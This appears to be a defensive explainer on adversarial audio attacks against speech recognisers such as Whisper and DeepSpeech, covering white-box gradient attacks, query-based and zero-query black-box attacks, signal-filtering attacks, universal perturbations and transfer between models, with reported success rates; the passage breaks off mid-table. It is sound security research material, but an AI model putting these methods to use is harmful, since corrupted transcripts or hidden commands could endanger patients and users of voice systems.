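# Defending speech recognition against adversarial audio when the attacker cannot see the model

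## What is an audio adversarial example, and what can the attacker and the defender see?

An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has deliberately altered so that a speech recogniser outputs something different from what a person hears. A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, is software that turns recorded speech into text. Phone assistants, call transcription and medical dictation depend on it. The change to the original audio is called the perturbation, and it is usually so quiet that a listener notices a faint hiss or nothing at all.

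Researchers first found the effect in image classifiers. For speech, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 recordings from a public collection and picked ten wrong sentences for each. In every case they found a small perturbation that made the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence, letter for letter. They had DeepSpeech's parameters (the learned numbers inside its neural network), and computing the perturbation for a single recording took about an hour on one graphics card. Someone who wants to corrupt a hospital's dictation often won't have the recogniser's parameters, but the underlying problem is the same, and it is easiest to understand when the parameters are known.

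### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. Most recognisers first convert the samples into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. To do this, they cut the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the energy at each frequency in each window. They then group the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch (the Mel scale) and take the logarithm of the energy in each band, because perceived loudness is also roughly logarithmic.

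Whisper is a typical case. OpenAI trained this family of recognisers on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released it openly. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Whisper uses 16,000 samples per second, 80 frequency bands, and windows of 25 milliseconds that start every 10 milliseconds. Five seconds of speech is therefore 80,000 samples, which become a grid of about 500 windows by 80 frequency bands. A neural network called the encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors that represent the speech in context.

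Recognisers differ in how they turn audio into text. Those that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), such as DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0, label each short frame of audio with a letter, a space or a "blank". The software then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. In Carlini and Wagner's example, with a dash for the blank, the frame labels "a a b – – b" collapse to "a b b". A blank between two identical letters keeps them from being merged. Many label sequences collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences.

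Whisper has an encoder and a decoder. The decoder is a second network that produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the step as

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

where $h$ is the encoder's output, $c$ is a short prompt that sets things like the language and the task, and $y_{<i}$ is everything the decoder has produced so far. Each step is a choice among more than 50,000 tokens, as Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) note in *TransferBreaker*, and a wrong choice becomes part of the input to the next one. A CTC recogniser has no such feedback: Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, point out that it treats its labels as independent of each other, which is why engineers usually add a separate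 language model.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the output fits the correct transcript and large when it does not. An attacker adjusts the audio instead of the parameters.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do. With $x$ for the original audio, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $f$ for the recogniser, $y$ for the correct text and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the attacker wants

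$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

so the loss should be as large as possible while the perturbation stays within a size limit $\epsilon$. In a targeted attack the attacker has a particular text in mind, puts it in place of $y$, and minimises the loss instead. The loss stands in for the thing the attacker really cares about, wrong words, because a count of wrong words gives no hint of which way to move a sample.

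The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio, which gives for every sample the direction that would make the transcript worse. They nudge every sample a little that way. If the perturbation has outgrown its limit, they pull it back to the nearest permitted one (the "projection"), and then they repeat the whole thing, typically a hundred times or more:

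$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta_t),\, y)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the nudge and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. The untargeted version is still called gradient descent, although it climbs the loss rather than descending it. Both versions need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters.

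Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because they must produce one specific sentence, while an untargeted attack can succeed by producing gibberish. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran both kinds on Whisper with full access to its parameters. On the medium-sized model, an untargeted perturbation took about two minutes per recording and a targeted one about 25. The targeted attack produced the exact chosen sentence for 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the version of Whisper, but these percentages are rough because there were only 17 recordings. The first token was especially hard to change, so they had to give it extra weight.

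Opinions differ on whether untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner thought them "usually not interesting" for audio, but they had in mind a recogniser that misspells one word. More recent untargeted attacks pose a different kind of problem because they can leave almost nothing of the transcript intact.

### Counting the wrong words

The usual yardstick is the word error rate (WER): substituted, deleted and inserted words, added up and divided by the number of words actually spoken. Take a patient who says "I need urgent medical help" and a transcript that reads "all is well no help needed", an illustration (not a measured result) from Panwar, Singh and Singh (2022), in *DeepAdversaryDefense*. The best alignment is this:

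| Spoken | I | need | urgent | medical | help | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | all | is | well | no | help | needed |
| Error | substitution | substitution | substitution | substitution | none | insertion |

Four substitutions and one insertion make five errors over five spoken words, so the WER is 100%. The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of inserted words.

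WER does not measure meaning. In the table, "help" counts as correct although the sentence around it now means the opposite. Dropping "no" from a ten-word sentence about allergies counts as one deletion and gives a WER of 10%, which might seem acceptable for dictation.

WER also needs to be read carefully when the attack is targeted. For untargeted attacks, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) compares the transcript with the true text, so a high WER means the attacker did well. For targeted attacks, it compares the transcript with the attacker's chosen sentence, so a low WER means the attacker did well.

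### How loud is the perturbation?

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation, on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{power of speech}}{\text{power of perturbation}}$$

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the perturbation's power, at 27 dB about 500 times ($10^{2.7} \approx 501$), and at 40 dB 10,000 times.

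*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) gives 20 to 25 dB as a rule of thumb for when people typically struggle to notice the noise. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 dB, which they enforce by capping every sample of the perturbation at $\sqrt{P/10^{2.7}}$, where $P$ is the average power of the speech. This cap is about 4.5% of the speech's typical (root-mean-square) amplitude. On roughly four hours of Polish recordings treated this way, standard software measures scored intelligibility at 0.97 out of 1 and quality at 3.0 on a scale that runs to about 4.5. Nafez and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words.

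The pauses matter because speech can hide a perturbation that would be audible in silence. *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) bases its attack on this effect, called frequency masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones near it in frequency. SNR averages over the whole recording and doesn't account for masking, so it is only a rough guide to what a person would notice. Decibel figures in this literature also don't all measure the same quantity. Carlini and Wagner report an average distortion of −31 dB, but they compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, so that figure does not translate directly into an SNR of 31 dB.

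Adversarial perturbations can cause far more transcription errors than random noise under the same limit. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested this by adding either random noise or a PGD perturbation to 1,000 recordings, with the same limit on each sample. Whisper's WER was 5.25% on the clean audio. At one small limit, it was 5.21% with random noise and 38.46% with PGD. At a limit twenty times larger, it was 6.14% with random noise and 95.52% with PGD. wav2vec 2.0 was affected much less at the small limit, with a WER of 10.06% under PGD, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to show which design is safer.

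Olivier and Raj's measurements support the same point. For one of the smaller Whisper models, white noise as loud as the speech gave a WER of 77.9%, while a PGD perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the speech's power gave 80.4%. A recogniser that works well in a noisy ward may therefore still be easy to attack, so a vendor's noise tests are weak evidence of how well it resists attacks.

### Files and loudspeakers

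All of this assumes that the recogniser receives exactly the samples the attacker computed, which is true when the attacker can submit or alter an audio file. When a loudspeaker plays the audio across a room to a microphone, the equipment, echoes and background noise all change the samples, and a carefully tuned perturbation may no longer work. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, treats the telephone network as a further case, with its own compression and lost packets, and places MP3 compression between a clean file and a phone line.

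Carlini and Wagner, Wu and Rajan, and Olivier and Raj all worked with audio files. Their results apply most directly to dictation that a clinician records and uploads, and less directly to a spoken command in an operating theatre or to an AI scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note.

Live speech also creates a timing problem, since an attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to a sentence nobody has spoken yet. One way around this is a universal perturbation, which is computed once and can be added to any speech. Olivier and Raj fitted one to 70 sentences so that Whisper would mistake the language of the speech. On other recordings, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points at an SNR of almost 40 dB. They tested it only on files. In 2022 they judged that their attacks could not yet work over the air on live speech, but noted that other groups had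 managed over-the-air and real-time attacks on other recognisers.

### Who can see what

A description of the setting should specify what the attacker knows about the recogniser, what the attacker knows about the defence, and what the defender can access. The common description of a recogniser as a "black box" leaves unclear who cannot see inside it.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's parameters, and hence its gradients, and black-box otherwise. In a black-box attack, the service may return probabilities along with the text, or only the transcript. In an example of the first kind from Abdullah and colleagues, a recording of "lock" might come back as LOCK 90%, LOOK 7%, LOKK 3%. With both kinds of service, the attacker can send trial recordings, or queries, and learn from the results, but must pay fees and faces a growing risk that someone notices. The most restricted attackers,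 such as a caller whose phone company or government transcribes the line, cannot query the recogniser at all.

Even that last attacker may know a good deal about the model. In the case Nafez and colleagues study, an organisation takes a public base model such as Whisper, trains it further on its own recordings, and keeps the result private. The attacker never queries the private model, but can download the base model and compute gradients on it.

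An attack's success can also depend on how the recogniser chooses its final text. Carlini and Wagner found a way to make their perturbations even quieter, but these worked reliably only when DeepSpeech used its simplest method. With beam search, which weighs several candidate texts at once, the transcript often moved towards the target without matching it.

Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. Suppose a hospital passes all audio through a cleaning step $C$ before recognition. A non-adaptive attacker ignores this step and attacks $f(x+\delta)$, while an adaptive attacker knows about it and attacks $f(C(x+\delta))$. Prescott and colleagues warn that a cleaning step that seems to defeat an attack may have removed the perturbation, or may only have made the gradient hard to compute, a problem that a better attacker can get around.

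An attacker may know about the model or the defence without knowing about both. The non-adaptive attacker in Prescott and colleagues' experiments knows every parameter of the recogniser but does not know that a cleaning step exists. Nafez and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows exactly how the defender trained the private model to resist attacks but has never had access to the model.

The defender's options depend on whether it runs the model itself. A hospital that runs its own recogniser can retrain it and test it by attacking it with PGD. A hospital that buys transcription from a vendor can act only on the audio before sending it and on the text it gets back.

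| Access to the recogniser | What an attacker can do with it | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Compute the perturbation directly | Retrain the model; run white-box tests |
| Text and probabilities | Estimate useful changes from many queries | Process the audio first; look for odd probabilities |
| Text only | The same, with less information per query | Process the audio first; check the text afterwards |
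| None | Craft audio on another model and hope it carries over | Control who can submit or alter audio |

The attacker and the defender may have different levels of access to the model. If a vendor has built its service on a public model and an attacker guesses which one, the attacker can compute gradients on that model, which is closely related to the vendor's recogniser. The hospital that relies on the service, meanwhile, sees only the text it returns.

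## How can someone attack a recogniser they cannot inspect?

An attacker without the recogniser's parameters cannot compute the gradient that projected gradient descent needs. If the service answers queries, they can send it altered recordings and work out from the answers which changes help. If it doesn't, they can compute gradients on another model and hope the resulting audio also fools the target, or filter the sound in a way that tends to confuse recognisers in general. A vendor can hinder query attacks by withholding scores and limiting queries, but it cannot control what someone does with a public model on their own computer.

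### Searching by trial and error

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small network that recognises single words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". For each recording, the network returned a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The attack used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. It starts with many copies of the recording, each with a little random noise added. The attacker sends every copy to the network and checks the probability of the word they want it to output. Copies that raise this probability are more likely to supply parts for the next batch, which gets some fresh noise before the cycle repeats.

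In tests using audio files and a limit of 500 rounds, 87% of 4,500 attempts made the network choose the attacker's word. The noise affected only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in each sample, so it was at most about 0.8% of the maximum amplitude. When 23 people listened to the successful clips, they gave the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

Whole sentences are much harder, because there are far more possible outputs and the audio is longer. One approach is to estimate the gradient from the scores. The attacker changes one sample slightly, queries the recogniser again and sees how the loss moves:

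$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a change to sample $i$ alone. Testing each sample separately takes one query per sample, or about 80,000 queries for a single step on five seconds of audio. Practical methods reduce this number but still need many queries. Taori and colleagues (2019) combined gradient estimation with a genetic algorithm to attack DeepSpeech. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that their attack took about 300,000 queries and succeeded only 35% of the time.

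Attacks like these need scores, so a vendor can block them by returning only text. Most vendors already do, according to *ALIF* (2024). Attackers then asked whether the text alone would be enough.

### Working from the transcript alone

Zheng and colleagues' attack, Occam, needs nothing but the transcript. With $x$ for the original recording, $x'$ for the altered one, $t$ for the attacker's text and $D$ for the distance between the two recordings, it tries to solve

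$$\min_{x'} \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } f(x') = t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any recording that misses the chosen text by even one word counts as infinitely bad, so near misses give the attacker no guidance.

The point where the output changes is also harder to find in speech than in images. An attacker can blend a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and watch for the point where an image classifier's label changes. When *PhantomSound* (2023) tried the equivalent with two pieces of audio, Google's speech-to-text service rejected the mixture and returned nothing. A service may return no text for a wide range of mixtures of two recordings, even if it transcribes each recording well.

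The Occam attack starts with a synthetic voice speaking the target text, which the recogniser transcribes correctly. The attacker moves this audio towards the original recording until the transcript is about to change. The search then alters one group of samples at a time, keeping a change only if the recogniser still returns the target text and the audio is closer to the original. It also tracks which directions of change have worked so far.

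In 2021, Zheng and colleagues reported 100% success with ten common voice commands on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. That rate is less impressive than it seems, because the search starts with a recording that already succeeds and keeps only versions that still do. The attacker uses the queries to make the perturbation quieter. After about 30,000 queries, the average SNR was 14.37 dB, so the original audio had about 27 times the power of the perturbation, which is still loud enough to hear easily.

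### Why the number of queries matters so much

Besides costing money, each query takes time. At one second per query, 30,000 queries would take more than eight hours. This gives the attacker a single altered recording, and they have to start again for the next one. A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical recordings, as Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*.

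Much of the research since then has therefore been about using fewer queries. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) limits the attack to a maximum number of queries, a "query budget", and claims better success with far fewer queries than earlier black-box methods. The published counts are only accurate to an order of magnitude, though. Zheng and colleagues report about 30,000 queries for Occam, while Fang and colleagues give about 10,000 in their overview of earlier attacks and 30,000 in their own comparison.

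An attacker who can see the recogniser's confidence scores can need far fewer queries. Devil's Whisper, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2020, needed only about 1,500 because it used the scores from commercial services to build a substitute for the target. When Zheng and colleagues ran it on five services, three of which returned no scores, it succeeded about half the time.

### Crafting the audio on other models

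In a surrogate-based attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation entirely on models they have. But a perturbation tuned to one recogniser tends to exploit that recogniser's peculiarities and fail on others.

Zheng and colleagues' second attack, NI-Occam, tried to get round this by putting recognisable traces of a spoken command into a song. They crafted the audio on an open-source recogniser, Kaldi, and played it through a loudspeaker to Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon's Echo and an iFlytek device. In 2021, it worked 52% of the time at an SNR of 9.65 dB, without any queries. Volunteers who heard the recordings once could make out the command in only 6.4% of them.

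ZQ-Attack (Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses several surrogates at once, because a perturbation that fools recognisers with quite different designs probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them. The surrogates are four small public models from Nvidia. Two of them, ContextNet and Citrinet, use convolutional networks, which are good at picking up local patterns in a spectrogram. The other two are versions of Conformer, which uses Transformers, and these are better at relating distant parts of a recording.

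The attack begins with a synthetic voice speaking the target command. The attacker lays this over a song and looks for the position and the lowest volume at which all four surrogates still output the command. This gives the optimisation a much better starting point than silence or random noise.

Next comes a form of gradient descent that visits the surrogates one after another, in a new random order each round. At each surrogate, it averages gradients taken at the current perturbation and at the versions just produced for the surrogates before it. In this way, an update for one model takes account of the others. The loss also rewards audio whose acoustic features resemble those of the spoken command. Loudness is limited sample by sample, in proportion to the song:

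$$|\delta_i| \le \epsilon\,|x_i|$$

The louder the song is at a given moment, the larger the perturbation can be. Crafting the perturbation takes about ten minutes on one graphics card. The average success rate was 81.25% with one surrogate, 98.75% with two and 100% with four. The perturbation was also 5.35 dB quieter with four surrogates than with one.

Fang and colleagues tested ten short commands, such as "open the door" and "send a text", on Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI's Whisper service. All ten worked on all four services, at an average SNR of 21.91 dB. All ten also worked on Siri and Alexa, at 15.77 dB, when played through a loudspeaker about 10 cm from the device in a quiet office.

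Fang and colleagues counted a command as a success if at least one of the recordings they made for it produced exactly the right text. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot know which recording that will be. On 16 open-source recognisers, the success rate by this measure was again 100%, but an individual recording worked 65.19% of the time on average. Ten of those 16 were also larger versions of the surrogates. In the loudspeaker test, an average of 6.6 out of ten recordings per command worked, with up to three attempts each. An attacker with one chance should expect a success rate closer to two in three than to 100%.

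Listeners could also sometimes make out the hidden command. Fang and colleagues played ten recordings from each of several attacks to 38 people, first over laptop speakers and then over noise-cancelling headphones. With ZQ-Attack, listeners mostly reported noise over speakers, and after hearing the audio twice they recognised the command in 3.68% of cases over speakers and 22.63% over headphones. For Occam, the corresponding figures were 35.79% and 54.74%, and listeners described its audio as normal in only 5.26% of responses over speakers. Both attacks start from a spoken version of the command, which is probably why some of it remains audible. The carrier was always a song, so the study did not test how well a command would hide in a doctor's dictation.

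Fang and colleagues also tried four defences on the online services. Two of them process the audio before recognition. One smooths each sample with its neighbours, and the other reduces the sampling rate and then raises it again. At the strongest settings tested, the attack still succeeded on at least nine of the ten commands on every service. But these settings were mild, because even the lowest sampling rate, 10 kHz, preserves frequencies up to 5 kHz, where most of the information in speech lies.

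The other two defences look for inconsistencies. One transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks it against the start of the full transcript. The other compares transcripts from several recognisers, assuming that an adversarial example will fool only one of them. Neither stopped any commands. The second defence's failure is unsurprising because the attack is built to produce the same text from different models, which makes agreement between two recognisers weak evidence that a transcript is right. The attack isn't designed to evade any of these defences, so an attacker who adapted to them might do better still.

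### Filtering the sound

Some attacks need no surrogate model and hardly any queries. They assume that recognisers use parts of the sound that people don't need in order to understand speech.

The best known is the Kenansville attack, which Abdullah and colleagues published in 2020. Jayawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Fine-Tuning of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems against Signal Processing Attacks*, describe how it works. The attacker splits the recording into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, deletes the weak ones and turns the rest back into sound. If $X_k$ is the component at frequency $k$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, then

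$$\hat{X}_k = \begin{cases} X_k & \text{if } |X_k| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the threshold is too low, the recogniser still gets the words right, and if it is too high, people can't understand the recording either. The attacker finds a value in between by binary search, raising the threshold when the transcript is still correct and lowering it when the transcript has changed. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width, far fewer than Occam's 30,000 queries.

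Kenansville is untargeted, so it can garble a dictated sentence but can't turn it into a particular wrong dose. Jayawardena and colleagues note that nobody has a clean signal-processing attack that produces a chosen text. Wu and Rajan criticise the method for doing nothing to ensure that the result sounds like the original, and its evaluation for not measuring how much the text changes.

In 2022, Wu and Rajan proposed an attack that alters the components of a recording that louder sounds mask. One version deletes these components, and two others raise them to the edge of audibility. Applying the change to the whole recording requires no queries to the recogniser. The attacker can instead alter only the frames that matter most to the transcript, but finding them means silencing each frame in turn and querying the recogniser each time. Wu and Rajan tested the attack by submitting audio files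 to DeepSpeech, Google's service and an older open-source recogniser called Sphinx.

Abdullah and colleagues found that adding white noise to a recording helps protect a recogniser against Kenansville, because the noise puts some power back into the frequencies the attack emptied. They then designed a successor, Yeehaw Junction, that also flattens the strongest peaks in the spectrum, which added noise cannot restore. They designed it for audio CAPTCHAs, tests that people can pass but software can't, but defenders should expect attackers to adapt in the same way.

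### One perturbation for any speech

The attacks so far change a recording the attacker already has. Live speech calls for a universal perturbation.

Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, evolved one with a genetic algorithm, using only transcripts. They had maritime radio in mind, where software may transcribe emergency calls. The perturbation is a four-second pattern of short noise bursts, repeated for as long as the speech lasts. The bursts imitate abrupt consonants such as "p", "t" and "k", which recognisers often find difficult. The algorithm looks for

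$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CER}\big(f(x_i+\delta), f(x_i)\big) - 10\,\max\big(0,\; E(\delta) - \alpha E(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where CER is the character error rate (WER counted in letters rather than words) and $E$ is the average energy on the Mel scale. The second term penalises noise whose energy exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the speech's energy.

The standard settings were 100 candidates, 30 generations and ten training recordings. That implies up to 30,000 transcriptions, about the same as Occam, but the attacker pays for them only once. The results for wav2vec 2.0, whose WER on clean speech was 7.1%, depended heavily on loudness:

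| Noise limit $\alpha$ | Average WER | Recordings with WER above 20%, best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 40.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.2% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 92.6% |

This is loud compared with the other attacks. A limit of 0.5 allows noise with half the energy of the speech, which listeners can hear, but they could still understand the words. In a test with 19 people and eight badly mistranscribed clips, the listeners made far fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0, and most said the speech took little or no effort to follow. People can therefore hear an attack without recognising it as one, especially on a channel where they expect noise.

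Whisper held up better. Reif and colleagues also found it awkward to attack by query, because the same recording did not always give the same transcript and small changes in the noise often had no effect. On average, noise evolved on wav2vec 2.0 did more damage to Whisper than noise evolved on Whisper itself. An attacker can thus turn a query-based attack into a transfer attack by querying a model on their own computer, where nobody charges for the queries or monitors them.

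For the maritime test, Reif and colleagues used synthetic recordings of standard radio phrases and did not test real radio traffic. The attack was more successful on these recordings than on ordinary read English against both recognisers. They attributed this to the recordings being more alike. Any setting with formulaic speech may have the same problem.

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, used surrogate models to create a universal perturbation. They optimised it on the small version of Whisper with 500 recordings, and at the same time on several models that identify speakers, so that the speech would also seem to come from a particular person. To disrupt the text, they pushed every recording towards one fixed phrase, because this carried over to other recognisers better than maximising the error. They counted an attack as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript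 were wrong, which happened for 84.0% of recordings with Tencent's service, 84.2% with Alibaba's and 60.0% with iFlytek's.

Sun and colleagues describe the perturbation as imperceptible, but their own measurements contradict this. The SNR was −6.96 dB, so the noise had about five times the power of the speech, and software rated the sound quality at 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The loss term meant to hide the noise improved the SNR by less than 0.1 dB. An older attack in their comparison succeeded every time on all three services, but its noise was about 150 times as powerful as the speech. Almost any noise that loud will defeat a recogniser, so a success rate means little unless the noise level is reported with it.

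### The attacks side by side

| Attack | Goal | Queries to the target | Audibility | Delivery | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, 2018 | Targeted, single words | Up to 500 rounds of many queries; needs scores | 89% of labels unchanged | File | 87% |
| Occam, Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | Targeted | About 30,000; needs text only | 14.37 dB | File | 100% on five services |
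| NI-Occam, Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | Targeted | None | 9.65 dB | Loudspeaker | 52% on five assistants |
| ZQ-Attack, Fang and colleagues, 2024 | Targeted | None | 21.91 dB (file), 15.77 dB (loudspeaker) | Both | 100% of commands, best of several recordings |
| Kenansville, 2020 | Untargeted | A handful; needs text only | Depends on how much it removes | File | Depends on how much it removes |
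| Wu and Rajan, 2022 | Untargeted | None, or one per frame | Designed to stay masked | File | Changed text on three recognisers |
| Reif and colleagues, 2025 | Untargeted, universal | Up to about 30,000, once; needs text only | Audible bursts | File | WER above 20% for up to 86% of recordings ($\alpha$ = 0.5, wav2vec 2.0) |
| DUAP, Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Untargeted text, universal | None | −6.96 dB | File | 60% to 84% on three services |

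The success column uses different standards for different attacks. ZQ-Attack succeeds only if the recogniser transcribes a chosen command exactly, whereas Reif and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one word in five is wrong.

### Do the attacks still work on commercial services?

Vendors update their recognisers without notice, so a result from 2021 may not apply to the service a hospital buys today. But when Fang and colleagues ran Occam again for their 2024 comparison, it still succeeded with all ten commands on Azure, Tencent and Alibaba, and on OpenAI's service too. KENKU, a 2023 attack that needs only a few queries, worked on Azure but failed with every command on Alibaba. Fang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had changed its system in the meantime.

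The most recent commercial figures come from Sun and colleagues, who cite the Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek services as of November 2025. Besides their own attack, they tested AdvDDoS, a zero-query attack from 2023 designed for commercial recognisers. AdvDDoS succeeded on 18.0% of recordings with Tencent, 54.4% with Alibaba and 37.3% with iFlytek. The services may have become harder to attack since 2023, but the test recordings and the definition of success could also explain low figures.

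Published tests of Azure, Google or OpenAI from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Newer attack research often does not test live services. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), for example, reports only offline experiments on public models. For most vendors a hospital might use, the evidence is therefore at least two years old and does not settle whether the current service is vulnerable. OpenAI is a partial exception because the service that Fang and colleagues attacked was running Whisper large-v2, a public model. Anyone can repeat that part of the experiment on the same parameters, whatever OpenAI's service runs now.

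## When does audio crafted on one recogniser fool another?

Published results on transfer attacks seem to conflict. In one 2026 study, audio crafted on public recognisers ruined the transcripts of private models fine-tuned from them. In another 2026 study, audio crafted on wav2vec 2.0 had almost no effect on Whisper. The studies differ in how closely the models were related and in how much the attacker could alter each recording. Some older experiments help separate the effects of these two differences.

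Mathematically, transfer depends on how well two gradients agree. Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate with loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ and uses it on a target with loss $\mathcal{L}_t$. If each sample may change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to move every sample by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. With the first-order approximation that Nafez and colleagues use, the effect on the target is then

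$$\mathcal{L}_t(x+\delta, y) - \mathcal{L}_t(x, y) \approx \epsilon \,\big\langle \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t(x,y),\; \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_s(x,y) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers sample by sample and adding up the results. If the two gradients point the same way, the sum is positive and the target's loss goes up. If they are unrelated, the positive and negative products mostly cancel out. An attacker who can't see the target therefore needs a surrogate that is sensitive to the same small changes in the sound.

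### Houdini, and the failures that followed

An early sign that this could work came from Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*. They had a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 and wanted to raise its word error rate directly. Counting wrong words gives no gradient, so they multiplied the count by a smooth measure of the model's preference for a wrong text:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

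Here $g$ is the score the model gives to a text, $y$ is the correct text, $\hat{y}$ is a wrong one, $\ell$ is the word error rate (WER) of $\hat{y}$ measured against $y$, and $\gamma$ is a random number drawn from a bell curve. The probability rises smoothly as the model comes to favour the wrong text, so the attacker can follow its gradient. At the smallest perturbation tested, the WER was 2.3 times as high as with the usual CTC loss.

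They then played some of the recordings to an Android phone running Google Voice. It got the clean version of "Her bearing was graceful and animated" nearly right, but its transcript of the altered version began "Mary was grateful then admitted". In a listening test, about 100 people could tell only 53.73% of the altered recordings from the originals, where guessing would give 50%.

Cisse and colleagues showed only a few of these transcripts and gave no success rate. The attack on Google Voice was also untargeted. When they tried to make their own model output a chosen sentence, it tended to output other wrong words unless that sentence sounded like the original.

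Later results for targeted attacks were even worse for the attacker. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) describe earlier evidence that targeted perturbations almost never transferred between DeepSpeech 2 models, even between two trained with the same settings and random seed. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) studied each stage of the recogniser to find the cause. They named six factors that affect targeted transfer: the type of input, the acoustic features computed from it, the recurrent network, the type of output, the vocabulary size and the sequence length.

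Longer target sentences are less likely to transfer intact. As a made-up example, if each word of a ten-word target had an 80% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, the whole sentence would come out right only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). An untargeted attack avoids this problem because any wrong words will do.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that differences between the models were the main obstacle. It argues that the perturbations in the failed experiments may have been fitted too closely to DeepSpeech, and that sturdier ones would transfer. Its example is CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise during optimisation and transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek's service. ZQ-Attack, which improved as it used more surrogate models, is consistent with this argument. If this is right,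 a failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a more careful attacker might succeed against it.

### Pretraining makes targeted transfer easier

Many recognisers since wav2vec 2.0 start with self-supervised pretraining. Engineers first train the network on recordings without transcripts, typically by hiding parts of the audio and training it to infer what was there. They then fine-tune it on transcribed speech. In pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the right representation of a hidden stretch from among wrong ones, while HuBERT, a similar model, learns to predict which group of sounds the stretch belongs to.

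Olivier and colleagues took 85 recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each an unrelated target sentence of similar length. They minimised the combined loss of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT for 10,000 steps, at an average SNR of 30 dB. To prevent the perturbation from overfitting, they used dropout, which randomly switched off parts of both networks during optimisation, and used a third model, Data2Vec, to choose which version to keep. They then tried the same audio on 12 other recognisers.

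| Target models | Agreement with the attacker's sentence | WER against the spoken words, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on the same kind of audiobook data as the surrogates | 50% to 81% | 100% |
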